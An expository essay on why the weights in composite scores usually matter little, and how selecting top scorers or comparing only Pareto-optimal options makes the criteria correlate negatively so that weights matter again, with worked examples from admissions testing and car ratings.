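# How optimizing a weighted sum of criteria breaks the correlations between them

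## Weighted sums and why their weights usually matter little

A composite score ranks people or things by a single number, a weighted sum of several measured qualities. Universities add test scores to school grades. Livestock breeders add up traits such as growth and fertility, and developers of language models grade answers against a rubric, a checklist of weighted items. In symbols, the score is

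S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a criterion (one measured quality) and each w is the weight it carries. A sum allows compensation: an applicant with poor grades can make up the shortfall with test points.

The choice of weights in such a score usually matters little for ordinary data, although people argue about it at length. Psychologists and statisticians have shown repeatedly since 1938 that quite different positive weights rank the same people in nearly the same order, provided that the criteria tend to rise and fall together. Many sets of people and things meet this condition before anyone selects from them or changes them, but it may stop holding once somebody uses the score to do either.

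### Two criteria, scored twice

Suppose a university has test scores and grades for a large pool of applicants. It first standardizes each criterion by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is then the product of each applicant's two standardized values, averaged over all applicants. It ranges from −1 to 1. If ρ is 1, each applicant's two standardized values are equal. If it is 0, neither criterion tends to rise with the other, and if it is negative, applicants who are strong on one tend to be weak on the other. In this example, ρ is 0.5.

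We can score each applicant twice, once with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and once with 0.75 on the test and 0.25 on grades. An applicant at +2 on the test and 0 on grades gets 1.0 with equal weights and 1.5 with unequal ones. Another at +0.8 on the test and +1.6 on grades gets 1.2 with equal weights and 1.0 with unequal ones. The two weightings rank this pair in opposite orders, so the weights can matter. How often they do depends on how many applicants in the pool have such lopsided scores.

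The correlation between the two scores measures their agreement. Call the equal-weight score A and the other one B, with weight w on the test and 1 − w on grades. Multiplying out, and using the fact that the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₁x₂ is ρ, gives three quantities:

- covariance of A and B (the average of their product) = 0.5(1 + ρ)
- variance of A (the square of its spread) = 0.5(1 + ρ)
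- variance of B = w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the agreement between the scores is

r = √[ 0.5(1 + ρ) / (w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ) ]

With w = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.96. With uncorrelated criteria it is still 0.89.

Subtracting one score from the other shows why. B equals A plus a quarter of the gap between the applicant's test score and grades, so all the disagreement comes from that gap. When the criteria correlate positively, applicants differ more in their overall level than in their gaps, and changing the weights has little effect. When the correlation is negative, applicants differ more in their gaps than in their overall level, so changing the weights has a larger effect.

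| Correlation between the criteria | Equal weights against 0.75/0.25 | Equal weights against the test alone | 0.75/0.25 against 0.25/0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 | 0.32 | −0.38 |

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, derived the same formula and drew attention to the 0.71 in the middle row. If two criteria do not correlate negatively, an equal-weight score correlates at least 0.71 with any other score whose weights are not negative, even one that ignores a criterion.

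### More criteria: the theorems of Wilks and Wainer

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that if enough criteria correlate positively with one another, two weighted sums of them will almost always correlate very highly, even when the weights differ.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose that every pair among n criteria correlates at ρ and that the weights add up to one. The variance of the composite is then ρ + (1 − ρ)Σw², where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. As the weight spreads over more criteria, Σw² shrinks toward zero, so the variance approaches ρ whatever the weights. The covariance between two differently weighted composites also approaches ρ, so their correlation approaches 1.

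Suppose every pair of criteria has correlation ρ = 0.5, and one score gives half the criteria three times the weight of the other half. This score correlates with the equal-weight score at 0.96 for two criteria, 0.99 for ten and 0.998 for fifty. Two 3:1 scores that favor opposite halves still correlate at 0.96 with ten criteria, compared with 0.85 with two. At ρ = 0, the 3:1 score correlates with the equal-weight score at 0.89 whether there are two criteria or fifty, because the criteria have no common part for additional ones to reinforce. The weights also have to be reasonably spread out. At ρ = 0.5, a score that puts all its weight on one of ten criteria correlates with the equal-weight score at only 0.74.

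Wilks compared scores with each other. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, asked how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights instead of regression weights to predict an outcome, such as later performance. Regression is the standard method of finding the weights that best fit known outcomes. (Psychologists call the inputs to such a prediction "predictors" and reserve "criterion" for the outcome.) As the subtitle suggests, equal weights lose little accuracy.

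Wainer starts from a single standardized predictor whose best weight is β. Using a different weight α reduces the explained share of the outcome's variance by (β − α)². If the best weight is 0.9, any weight between 0.8 and 1.0 lowers that share by at most one percentage point. Because the reduction is the square of the error in the weight, accuracy changes little near the best weight and drops steeply only far from it.

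The equal weights theorem extends this to k standardized, uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer states that giving each predictor a weight of 0.5 instead will, on average, lose less than k/96 of the variance, or about 2 percent for two predictors. The correct figure is k/48, twice as large, because a number spread evenly over that interval has an average squared distance of 1/48 from its midpoint. Wainer's integral leaves out the density of the distribution, which halves the result. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, note that Laughlin had found errors in the loss estimate a year earlier, but they still regard the conclusion as sound, which seems right because 4 percent is also small.

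The theorem applies only to small k, because four or more uncorrelated predictors with weights of that size would, on average, explain more than all of the variance. If the best weights vary independently of one another, the expected loss stays at k/48 even when the predictors correlate, although Wainer holds that it shrinks considerably. Positive correlation does increase the variance that the predictors explain together, so the loss becomes a smaller share of it. For two predictors, that share falls from about 8 percent at ρ = 0 to about 5 percent at ρ = 0.5.

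Wainer's other argument is that equal weights should lose less accuracy than regression weights when the formula is applied to new people. Regression weights partly fit chance features of the sample used to estimate them, and a few extreme cases can change them a lot. Equal weights aren't estimated from the sample, so they have neither problem.

### Random weights on real predictions

The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the best-known evidence in 1974. It grew out of the puzzle of why a formula fitted to an expert's own past ratings usually predicts better than the expert does. Dawes had supposed that the formula captured the expert's knowledge without the errors the expert made on bad days. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes how a research assistant tried random weights instead, fixing only their signs in advance so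 that a higher value on any criterion raised the predicted outcome. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each prediction problem.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports results for five problems. Each number below is a correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
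|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 personality scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

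Random weights did better than the judges in four problems and equally well in the fifth. They did better than the formulas fitted to the judges in three problems and slightly worse in two, which undercut the idea that those formulas worked because they distilled the judges' expertise. Equal weights did even better, as they had to, because the equal-weight score is in effect the average of all the random-weight scores. If several standardized scores each correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it more strongly than the average of their individual correlations, because averaging cancels part of what the scores do not share.

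Dawes said that the problem of finding the best weights has a "flat maximum", a term he borrowed from the decision researchers Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. Many different sets of positive weights perform almost as well as the best set, so the exact choice makes little difference to the ranking or its accuracy.

The results in the table are less uniform than their reputation suggests. The two rows on graduate grades use the same 90 students, so the table compares the formulas on four data sets. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from a rule that treated size, eccentricity and grayness alike, so the success of equal weights is unsurprising. The weights did matter in the psychiatric data, the largest set, with 861 patients, where regression explained 21 percent of the variance on new cases and equal weights explained 12 percent. Equal weights beat regression where the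 sample was small for the number of weights to estimate, as with ten predictors and 90 students. Dawes says stable regression weights require 15 or 20 cases per predictor.

Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, argued that equal weighting is rarely appropriate. In Newman's simulations it beat regression only when the sample had fewer than about 50 cases and the true weights were all positive and fairly close together. Part of the disagreement is over whether to compare methods by how often they win or by the size of their errors. Newman pointed out that one method can win nearly every comparison while the average errors of the two hardly differ, so equal weights can lose many comparisons narrowly even when the maximum is flat. But as Rozeboom (1979) pointed out in *Sensitivity of a linear composite of predictor items to differential item weighting*,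 the demonstrations in favor of equal weights assumed idealized sets of items, and nobody had made clear what happens when the pattern of variances and correlations is complicated.

### Does the ranking stay the same at the top?

Selection means picking the highest scorers from an existing set of options. Many employers and universities do it "top-down", filling places from the highest score down. Ree, Carretta and Earles (1998) apply Wilks's theorem to this practice in *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables Does Not Matter*. They argue that the weights don't matter because almost all weighted composites of the same variables correlate highly, so the rank order stays nearly the same.

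In the running example, suppose that test scores and grades are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, and that the university admits the top tenth of applicants. The equal-weight score and the 0.75/0.25 score then correlate at 0.96, yet switching from one to the other would give about a fifth of the places to different applicants.

Those applicants are close to the cut-off, though, so the quality of the class barely changes. If 0.75/0.25 are the right weights and the university uses equal ones, its class still beats the average applicant by 96 percent as much as the ideal class would. The choice of weights therefore matters little to the university. It matters a good deal more to an applicant near the cut-off, and "does not matter" is too strong when applied to the list of who gets in. With ten criteria instead of two, at the same 3:1 weights, about nine in ten names would be on both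 lists.

### The two conditions

Wainer states two requirements, and everything above depends on them.

Weights matter little only if each criterion has the correct sign. The flat maximum does not extend to a formula that adds a criterion it should subtract. For two standardized criteria, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have a correlation of zero. Wainer advises dropping any criterion whose direction is in doubt. The criteria must also be put on a common scale before they are added. At the time of these studies, serious applicants' scores on the Graduate Record Examination ran from about 500 to 800 and their grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0, so a raw sum of the two would rank applicants almost entirely by test score.

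The criteria must also correlate positively with one another. If they don't, the results can fail even when the score is set up correctly. An analyst can reverse or rescale a criterion, but the correlation between two correctly oriented criteria depends on the options being compared. In the bottom row of the first table, where the criteria correlate at −0.8, scores with equal weights and scores with 0.75/0.25 weights correlate at 0.55, and swapping the unequal weights reverses much of the ranking.

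### A correlation belongs to a set

The correlation of 0.5 between test scores and grades describes one pool of applicants. Dropping some applicants, adding others, or having them all prepare differently could change it. Stillwell and Edwards point out that, in decisions generally, removing options from consideration changes the correlations between criteria among the options that remain. So the positive correlations that make weights matter little describe the set of options before anyone acts on the score. Selection replaces that set with a subset, while optimization replaces it with new options by changing or producing options so that they score higher. Either can change the correlations, and the weights may then matter more.

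Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that a measure tends to stop being a good guide to what it measured once people begin to optimize it. It covers several mechanisms, including picking winners partly for their measurement error (regressional Goodhart) and pushing into unusual cases where old relations fail (extremal Goodhart). With composite scores, people also tend to confuse three different outcomes.

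Selection can change the correlation between criteria among the people selected. The university can compute the correlation between test scores and grades for the admitted class alone and compare it with the 0.5 in the whole pool. A fall toward zero or below is called decorrelation. A correlation means little unless the reader knows which group it describes.

Economists call the best available options the Pareto frontier. Here, these are the applicants whom nobody else beats on one criterion while at least matching them on the other. A class of a hundred drawn from a thousand applicants contains many people whom some classmate beats on both criteria, so the class and the frontier are different sets with different correlations. McClelland found that equal weights fail badly on the frontier.

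Finally, whether a criterion is neglected depends on its level, not on its correlation with the other criteria. Suppose every applicant moves ten hours a week from coursework to test practice, and as a result all test scores rise by one standard deviation while all grades fall by half of one. The composite rises under either set of weights even though grades have been neglected, and the correlation between the criteria is still exactly 0.5, because a uniform shift doesn't change applicants' relative positions. The correlation can also change without neglect. In the running example, the top tenth by equal weights average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both criteria, so neither is neglected, whatever the correlation within that group. When optimization yields a single product, such as one essay written to satisfy a rubric, there is no correlation to compute, only a level on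 each criterion.

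## Selecting the top scorers: what a cut-off on the sum does to correlations

Suppose again that the university admits the top tenth of its applicants by equal-weight score, from a pool in which test scores and grades correlate at 0.5. The cut-off is then a sum of 2.22 for the two standardized values. An applicant with an average test score needs grades 2.22 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 200 such applicants has them. An applicant whose test score is 2 standard deviations above the mean needs grades only 0.22 standard deviations above it, and about four in five such applicants have them.

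Among all applicants, grades average 0 for people with an average test score and +1 for people at +2 on the test. Among the admitted students, grades average about +2.5 for those with an average test score and about +1.3 for those at +2. A higher test score now goes with lower grades, because applicants with ordinary test scores needed exceptional grades to get in, while those with excellent test scores did not.

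Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be negatively correlated among hospital patients, because a patient without one of them must be there for some other reason. An admissions cut-off has a similar effect because it removes applicants whose weakness on one criterion isn't offset by strength on another.

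### A formula for the correlation among the selected

The size of the effect is easy to calculate from two quantities when the n criteria are standardized, normally distributed and equally weighted, with the same correlation ρ between every pair.

The square of the correlation between any one criterion and the sum is a. A criterion's covariance with the sum is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the variance of the sum is n times that, so

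a = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For two criteria at ρ = 0.5, a is 0.75.

The share of the sum's variance that selection removes is κ. Let t be the cut-off and i the mean of the selected, both in standard deviations of the sum above its average. For a normal distribution,

κ = i(i − t)

For the top tenth, t = 1.28 and i = 1.75, which gives κ = 0.83, so the admitted students' totals vary much less than the applicants'.

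Now split each criterion into a part that rises and falls with the sum and a remainder that is independent of it. The first part has variance a, and selection removes the share κ of that, so the criterion's variance falls from 1 to 1 − κa. The remainder keeps all its variance, because the cut-off acts only on the sum. The covariance between two criteria falls by the same amount, from ρ to ρ − κa. Dividing the new covariance by the new variance gives the correlation among the selected:

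r′ = (ρ − κa) / (1 − κa)

Before selection, the correlation is the covariance ρ divided by the variance 1. Selection subtracts κa from both, which reduces the covariance by a larger proportion, and the correlation turns negative once κa exceeds ρ. In the running example, κa is 0.83 × 0.75 = 0.62, so r′ is about −0.12/0.38, or −0.33.

| Share selected | Two criteria, ρ = 0.9 | Two criteria, ρ = 0.5 | Two criteria, ρ = 0 | Five criteria, ρ = 0.5 | Ten criteria, ρ = 0.5 |
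|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 90% | 0.86 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Top 50% | 0.75 | 0.04 | −0.47 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Top 10% | 0.53 | −0.33 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | −0.55 | −0.82 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Limit | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.11 |

Even mild selection lowers the correlation. For two criteria that correlate at 0.5 among all applicants, rejecting only the bottom tenth lowers the correlation to 0.36 among those admitted, and admitting about 44 percent lowers it to zero. The top-tenth row is realistic for graduate schools. *How selective are psychology graduate programs?*, a study of 253 doctoral programs, found an average selection ratio of 11 percent.

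The effect is weaker with more criteria. An applicant who is weak on one of five criteria can make up for it on any of the other four, so the trade-off between any two is weaker. With five criteria correlated at 0.5, selecting the top tenth removes the correlation but doesn't reverse it.

The bottom row gives the limit as the cut-off rises. The selected totals then bunch just above the cut-off, κ approaches 1, and r′ approaches (ρ − a)/(1 − a). Substituting for a turns the numerator into −(1 − ρ)/n and the denominator into (n − 1)(1 − ρ)/n. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

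r′ → −1/(n − 1)

The limit is the same for every positive ρ below 1. Among people with identical totals, anyone who scores higher on one criterion must score lower on the other n − 1 combined, whatever the correlation was in the pool.

I wouldn't give the limit much weight, though, because correlations approach it very slowly as selection gets stricter. If two criteria correlate at 0.5 in the pool, selecting even one applicant in a million only lowers the correlation to about −0.81. At realistic levels of selection, the correlation in the pool still matters a great deal. Among the top tenth of applicants, two criteria correlate negatively only if their correlation in the pool was below 0.71.

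### The weights inside the admitted class

Suppose the university ranks its admitted students again to award scholarships. The two criteria have equal spread within the class, so the earlier agreement formula applies, with a correlation between the criteria of −0.33 instead of 0.5. The equal-weight score and the 0.75/0.25 score correlate at 0.82 among the admitted students, compared with 0.96 among the applicants. The correlation between the 0.75/0.25 score and the 0.25/0.75 score drops from 0.85 to 0.34.

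A committee that could safely ignore the weights when admitting students therefore has more reason to think about them when choosing among the students it admitted. This applies mainly to scores with few criteria. If ten criteria correlate at 0.5 and half of them get three times the weight of the others, agreement with equal weights drops only from 0.99 in the full pool to 0.94 among the admitted students. The drop doesn't affect the admissions decision, which the committee made in the full pool, where the criteria still correlated at 0.5.

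### The applicants have not changed

The correlation fell because the calculation now leaves out nine applicants in ten. Every admitted student has the same test score and grades as before. Nobody has gamed the test or neglected coursework to prepare for it.

Selection also raises the average of each criterion. The gain, in standard deviations, is i times the criterion's correlation with the sum. With equal weights, this is the earlier figure of 1.5 for both criteria. With weights of 0.75 on the test and 0.25 on grades, the admitted students average 1.70 above the mean on the test and 1.22 on grades, so even the lightly weighted criterion rises a lot. The average of any criterion that correlates positively with the others also rises, as long as the weights are positive.

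A professor who knew only the admitted students might conclude that test-taking ability comes at the expense of diligence. That would be a mistake, because nothing in the example makes a student who improves on the test do worse in class. The trade-off is a property of the group that the cut-off picked out. (Breeders, who select again in every generation, also change the population they select from.)

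### How large the effect is in practice

*A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways of selecting people on simulated data. The simulation had 1,000 cases in which two criteria, A and B, correlated at 0.5, and each selection method kept half of them.

| How they selected the half | Correlation between A and B afterwards |
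|---|---|
| Highest on A alone | 0.33 |
| Cut-off on A, then a cut-off on B | 0.35 |
| Highest on 10A + B | 0.25 |
| Highest on 3A + B | 0.13 |
| Highest on A + B | 0.05 |

The last figure agrees with the 0.04 from the formula. When A and B started out uncorrelated, selecting on their sum gave −0.47, again as the formula predicts. (The worked example in their appendix, for the top 30 percent, has −0.148 where their own formula gives about −0.115.)

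All five rules reject the same number of people, so the differences come from how each rule combines the criteria. Separate cut-offs on A and B lower the correlation only a little, because a high score on B can't make up for failing on A. Adding the criteria lowers the correlation most when the weights are equal. With weights of 10 to 1, the sum is nearly the same as A, so a high score on B can offset only a small shortfall on A.

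Sackett and colleagues then looked at admissions to medical and dental studies in Belgium. About 30 percent of candidates passed, based on a composite of a science knowledge test, a cognitive ability test, a situational judgment test and a writing exercise. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, science knowledge and cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, which is surprisingly low for two such tests. Because the researchers had the composite scores, they could estimate the correlation among all candidates, using a method that goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903. The estimate was 0.46. The usual correction, which assumes that candidates were selected on the cognitive test alone, gave 0.16 and so missed nearly all of the drop.

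American SAT scores show the same pattern. In *Berkson Goes to College*, Allen Downey used a national survey in which about 1,400 young people had taken the test, and their verbal and math scores correlated at 0.73. Among those with a total of at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. Using the formula for normally distributed scores, I would expect only about −0.08, but that group probably contains only a few dozen people, and section scores stop at 800, which hides differences among students who are excellent at both.

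Downey also considered a college that admits students scoring 1220 or more but loses those above 1320 to more prestigious colleges. The correlation there was about −0.8, much more negative than at the elite college. In terms of κ, this makes sense because the correlation falls as the totals become more similar, and a narrow band removes nearly all the variation in the total, even though the students in it are less exceptional. The trade-off could therefore be stronger among students at a middling college than at a top one.

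The effect can also be modest. Sackett and colleagues collected studies of the correlation between cognitive ability and job interview ratings. The average correlation was 0.19 in 40 studies where the employer had used at most one of the two measures for selection, and 0.13 in 22 studies where the employer had used both, or may have. The second correlation is lower, as expected, but a strict cut-off on the sum would have pushed it well below zero even if employers had kept half of the candidates. Most of them presumably didn't select that way. They may have required a minimum test score, considered other qualities, or lost candidates who declined the job. The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways.

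### Judging a test by the students it let in

Universities often check an admissions test by correlating its scores with the later success of their students. The correlations tend to be low, and people have repeatedly taken this as a reason to drop the test. In a 1975 article in *Science*, Dawes argued that the correlations have to be low for any criterion that a graduate school uses to admit its students, whether or not the criterion is a good one. Razib Khan, in *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*, quotes the article and sets out the relation behind it:

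R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r) / (1 − r²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in success that two criteria explain together, r₁ and r₂ are their separate correlations with success, and r is their correlation with each other. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, each equals √[R²(1 + r)/2]. Suppose the two criteria together explain a quarter of the variation. Each then correlates with success at 0.43 if r is 0.5, but at only 0.29 if r is −0.33. The pair predicts success equally well in both cases, but each criterion alone has a weaker correlation with success in the second because students who are high on it tend to be low on the other.

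R² also falls in a selected class, because its students are more alike than the full set of applicants. Suppose test scores and grades each correlate at 0.5 with later success among all applicants in the running example. Among the top tenth by equal-weight score, each correlation is only 0.16.

Restriction of range, psychologists' usual explanation for such drops, explains only part of this one. It means that the students' scores are too alike to predict much. If the university had admitted the top tenth on the test alone, the test scores in the class would have had 41 percent of their original spread and a correlation of 0.23 with success. Selecting on the sum leaves more of the spread, 61 percent, but a lower correlation.

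The correlation can even change sign. In the Belgian data, the cognitive ability test correlated with grades at −0.07 among enrolled students and, after correction, at 0.16 among all candidates. For the science test, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Selection may also explain an odd result discussed in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022). At four American state universities, men who dropped out of science and engineering doctorates had averaged 742 on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), compared with 723 for men who finished. Compensation can reverse a positive relation, whereas restriction of range alone would only shrink it.

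In *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) went further and claimed that finding no correlation among admitted students is evidence that a test works. In their opening example, height had no significant correlation with points scored or with a general measure of a player's contribution among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, even though the players ranged from 5'9" to 7'3". Height helps, but a short player reaches the NBA only by being outstanding at other things.

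In one simulation, ten million applicants each had four hidden qualities that determined their chance of completing a degree. A test, grades, reference letters and a personal statement each measured these qualities with some error, and the university admitted the tenth of applicants with the highest sum of these four measures. If it had admitted everyone, 33.4 percent would have finished.

| The test in the simulation | Completion, selecting with the test | Completion, selecting without it | Relation of test to completion among students admitted with it |
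|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 52.0% | 55.1% | Negative |
| Informative, uncorrelated with the other criteria | 60.0% | 55.1% | Positive, but weaker than among applicants |
| The same, with 1.3 times the weight of the others | 60.0% | 55.1% | Close to zero |
| Informative, correlated with some of the other criteria | 62.8% | 60.8% | Zero |

When the test was useless, students who got in thanks to a high test score were weaker on the other criteria, which did matter, so high scorers finished less often. Test scores in that class correlated at about −0.25 with the other three criteria, close to the −0.26 that the formula gives for four uncorrelated normal criteria. Test scores correlated negatively with completion even when the university rejected only 5 percent of applicants. A test that has no correlation with completion among admitted students is therefore doing better than a useless test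 would.

I think this inference is sound only if the committee gave the test some weight. If the committee mostly ignored the scores, a useless test would also show a correlation near zero. A negative correlation doesn't prove that a test is useless either. When the simulated university admitted only 5 percent, the informative test in the last row also had a negative relation with completion. Huber and colleagues write that they know of no way to correct for compensatory selection, but Sackett and colleagues had done so for the Belgian students. The correction requires a record of the composite score, which a committee that judges each application as a whole usually doesn't have.

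Comparing students within similar programs can add to the problem. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, criticized a study that grouped physics students by the rank of their graduate program before estimating how well the GRE predicted completion. A student admitted to a highly ranked program with low scores probably had unusually good research experience or letters, so the grouping can make the test seem less predictive than it is. Leaving out the grouping can bias the estimate the other way, because good programs may themselves help students finish. Weissman expected the best estimate to lie between the two analyses.

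Dawes thought the clean solution was to admit some applicants without using the criteria, preferably at random. One psychology department came close by admitting doctoral students without regard to their GRE scores. According to *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* (1993), the scores of its 138 enrolled students varied as much as those of its 204 applicants and correlated with measures of performance at 0.55 to 0.70. Correlations elsewhere were typically between about 0.2 and the low 0.3s. This is a single small department, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, but the difference is large.

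A test that predicts well may still add little to admissions. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied 13,092 applications to an American master's program in public policy, 2,159 of which led to enrollment. They predicted grades in the first-semester economics and statistics courses from college grades and the quality of the applicant's college. Adding GRE scores raised the share of variation in grades that they could explain from 16 to 28 percent among enrolled students and from 18 to 35 percent among all applicants. The estimate for all applicants depends on a model's predictions of grades for people who never enrolled.

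The researchers then simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants by each prediction. Using the GRE changed the decision for 13 percent of applicants and raised the class's average grade from 3.58 to 3.63. When the predictions also included detailed information from transcripts, letters and essays, the gain from the GRE shrank to 0.03 grade points. Most applicants were far enough from the cut-off that the test did not change their outcome, and those admitted because of it were similar to the people they replaced. A university deciding whether to keep its test would learn more from this kind of comparison than from any correlation among its own students.

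## Comparing only the best options: why criteria trade off and weights matter again

A university fills hundreds of places at once, but many decisions select only one option, such as a car, a supplier or a budget. Most of the options are not good enough to be chosen, and choosing among the rest usually means accepting less on one criterion to get more on another.

Take six applicants for one scholarship, each marked out of 10 on the test and on grades.

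| Applicant | Test | Grades | Equal weights | 0.75 on the test, 0.25 on grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

One option dominates another if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. B dominates D, E and F, so those three score below B under any positive weights. No option dominates A, B or C, so they make up the Pareto frontier. On a graph with test scores on the horizontal axis and grades on the vertical axis, they form the outer edge of the cloud, and each step from A to C goes left and up.

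Test scores and grades correlate at 0.53 among the six applicants and at −0.93 among the three on the frontier. Which of those three wins depends on the weights. B wins with equal weights, but A wins when the test has a weight of 0.75.

The frontier is usually a small part of a large pool. If 1,000 applicants with unrelated test scores and grades are ranked by test score, the tenth is on the frontier only if their grades beat those of all nine above them, which has a one in ten chance. The applicant ranked nth likewise has a 1/n chance, so the frontier contains 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, applicants on average. The argument below therefore applies to choosing one winner or a few, not to admitting a class of a hundred.

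### McClelland's argument

The case for equal weights came from prediction problems, where a formula should be roughly right about everybody. McClelland objected that a decision-maker only needs to find the best option, so only the undominated options matter.

Two criteria may conflict across the whole set of options, as when cheaper ways of getting to work are slower. But even if they agree there, they must conflict on a two-criterion frontier. If we list the applicants on the frontier from the highest test score to the lowest, their grades must rise at every step, because otherwise one applicant would dominate the next. The rank-order correlation is therefore exactly −1. The ordinary correlation also depends on the spacing of the options and can lie anywhere between −1 and 0.

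To find typical values, McClelland used a family of curves on which each criterion runs from 0 to 1:

x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1

When a is 1, the frontier is a straight line, and gaining a point on one criterion means losing a point on the other. When a is 2, the frontier is a quarter circle. When a is 8, it is close to a square corner, and one option scores 0.92 on both criteria. McClelland treated a = 8 as the mildest trade-off worth analyzing, since someone who can get 0.92 on both criteria has little to decide. With 5,000 simulated options on each curve, the criteria correlated at −0.93 for a = 2, −0.86 for a = 3 and −0.73 for a = 8.

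*Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement* (Newman, 1976) lists quality points and prices for 24 car models. Quality and cheapness correlate at −0.66 across all 24, because better cars tend to cost more. Among the eight cars that no other model dominates on those two criteria, the correlation is −0.87.

McClelland concluded that correlations on two-criterion frontiers normally lie between −0.7 and −1, and invited readers to construct a reasonable exception. This is easy with only a few options. For example, the two ends of the curve and the option that scores 0.92 on both criteria have a correlation of −0.62. The range is therefore a rule of thumb, but the correlation is always negative.

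### What the wrong weights cost

When the criteria correlate at −0.93, the earlier agreement formula gives a correlation of only 0.35 between the equal-weight score and the 0.75/0.25 score. The equal-weight score then explains about 12 percent of the variance in the other score, compared with 92 percent when the criteria correlate at 0.5.

That figure overstates the damage, because a decision-maker does not need to rank the whole frontier correctly. McClelland's more useful measure is the true value of the option chosen using the wrong weights, divided by the highest true value available. On the quarter circle, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), which has a true value of 0.79. Using equal weights leads to (0.71, 0.71), which has a true value of 0.71. This is about 90 percent of the attainable value, even though equal weights rank the frontier very badly.

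The same calculation works for any a above 1. At the best option, the slope of the frontier matches the rate at which the weights exchange one criterion for the other, which gives

(x₂/x₁)ᵃ⁻¹ = (1 − w)/w

where w is the weight on the first criterion. Together with the equation of the curve, this fixes the winner for any weights. The table applies it to true weights of 0.75/0.25 and shows the share of attainable value that other weights keep.

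| Frontier | Equal weights | 0.67/0.33 | Everything on the first criterion | 0.25/0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.1 (severe trade-off) | 71% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| a = 2 | 89% | 99% | 95% | 60% |
| a = 3 | 94% | 99% | 89% | 76% |
| a = 8 (weak trade-off) | 98% | 100% | 80% | 92% |

Equal weights do little harm when the trade-off is weak, because one option is then good at everything. At a = 8, they keep at least 91.7 percent of the value whatever the true weights are. At a = 1.1, they can lose 46.7 percent, and they lose 11 percent even when the true weights are as close to equal as 0.6 and 0.4.

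Getting the weights in the right order recovers most of the loss. The 0.67/0.33 column uses what decision analysts call rank weights, which give the most important of k criteria a weight of k, the next k − 1, and so on down to 1. On the quarter circle, rank weights in the correct order keep at least 89 percent whatever the true weights are, while equal weights can fall to 71 percent. More precise weights add little. If the true weight is 0.25, any estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 keeps at least 95 percent. Weights in the wrong order lose far more, as the last column shows.

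### Twenty-four cars

Newman's data come from the Automobile Club of Southern California, which rated cars on eleven criteria. The club gave fuel economy 20 of 88 possible points, interior size 15 and a small turning circle 3. Some criteria conflicted, since cars with good acceleration, quiet interiors and strong crash protection tended to use more fuel.

The club's weights put the Volvo 164E first with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, just ahead of the Volvo, but the BMW scored only 59 with the club's weights and tied for eighth place. McClelland counts this as a loss of 13 percent, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The worst car scored 44, so the BMW's 9-point loss is 38 percent of the 24-point range between the best and worst cars.

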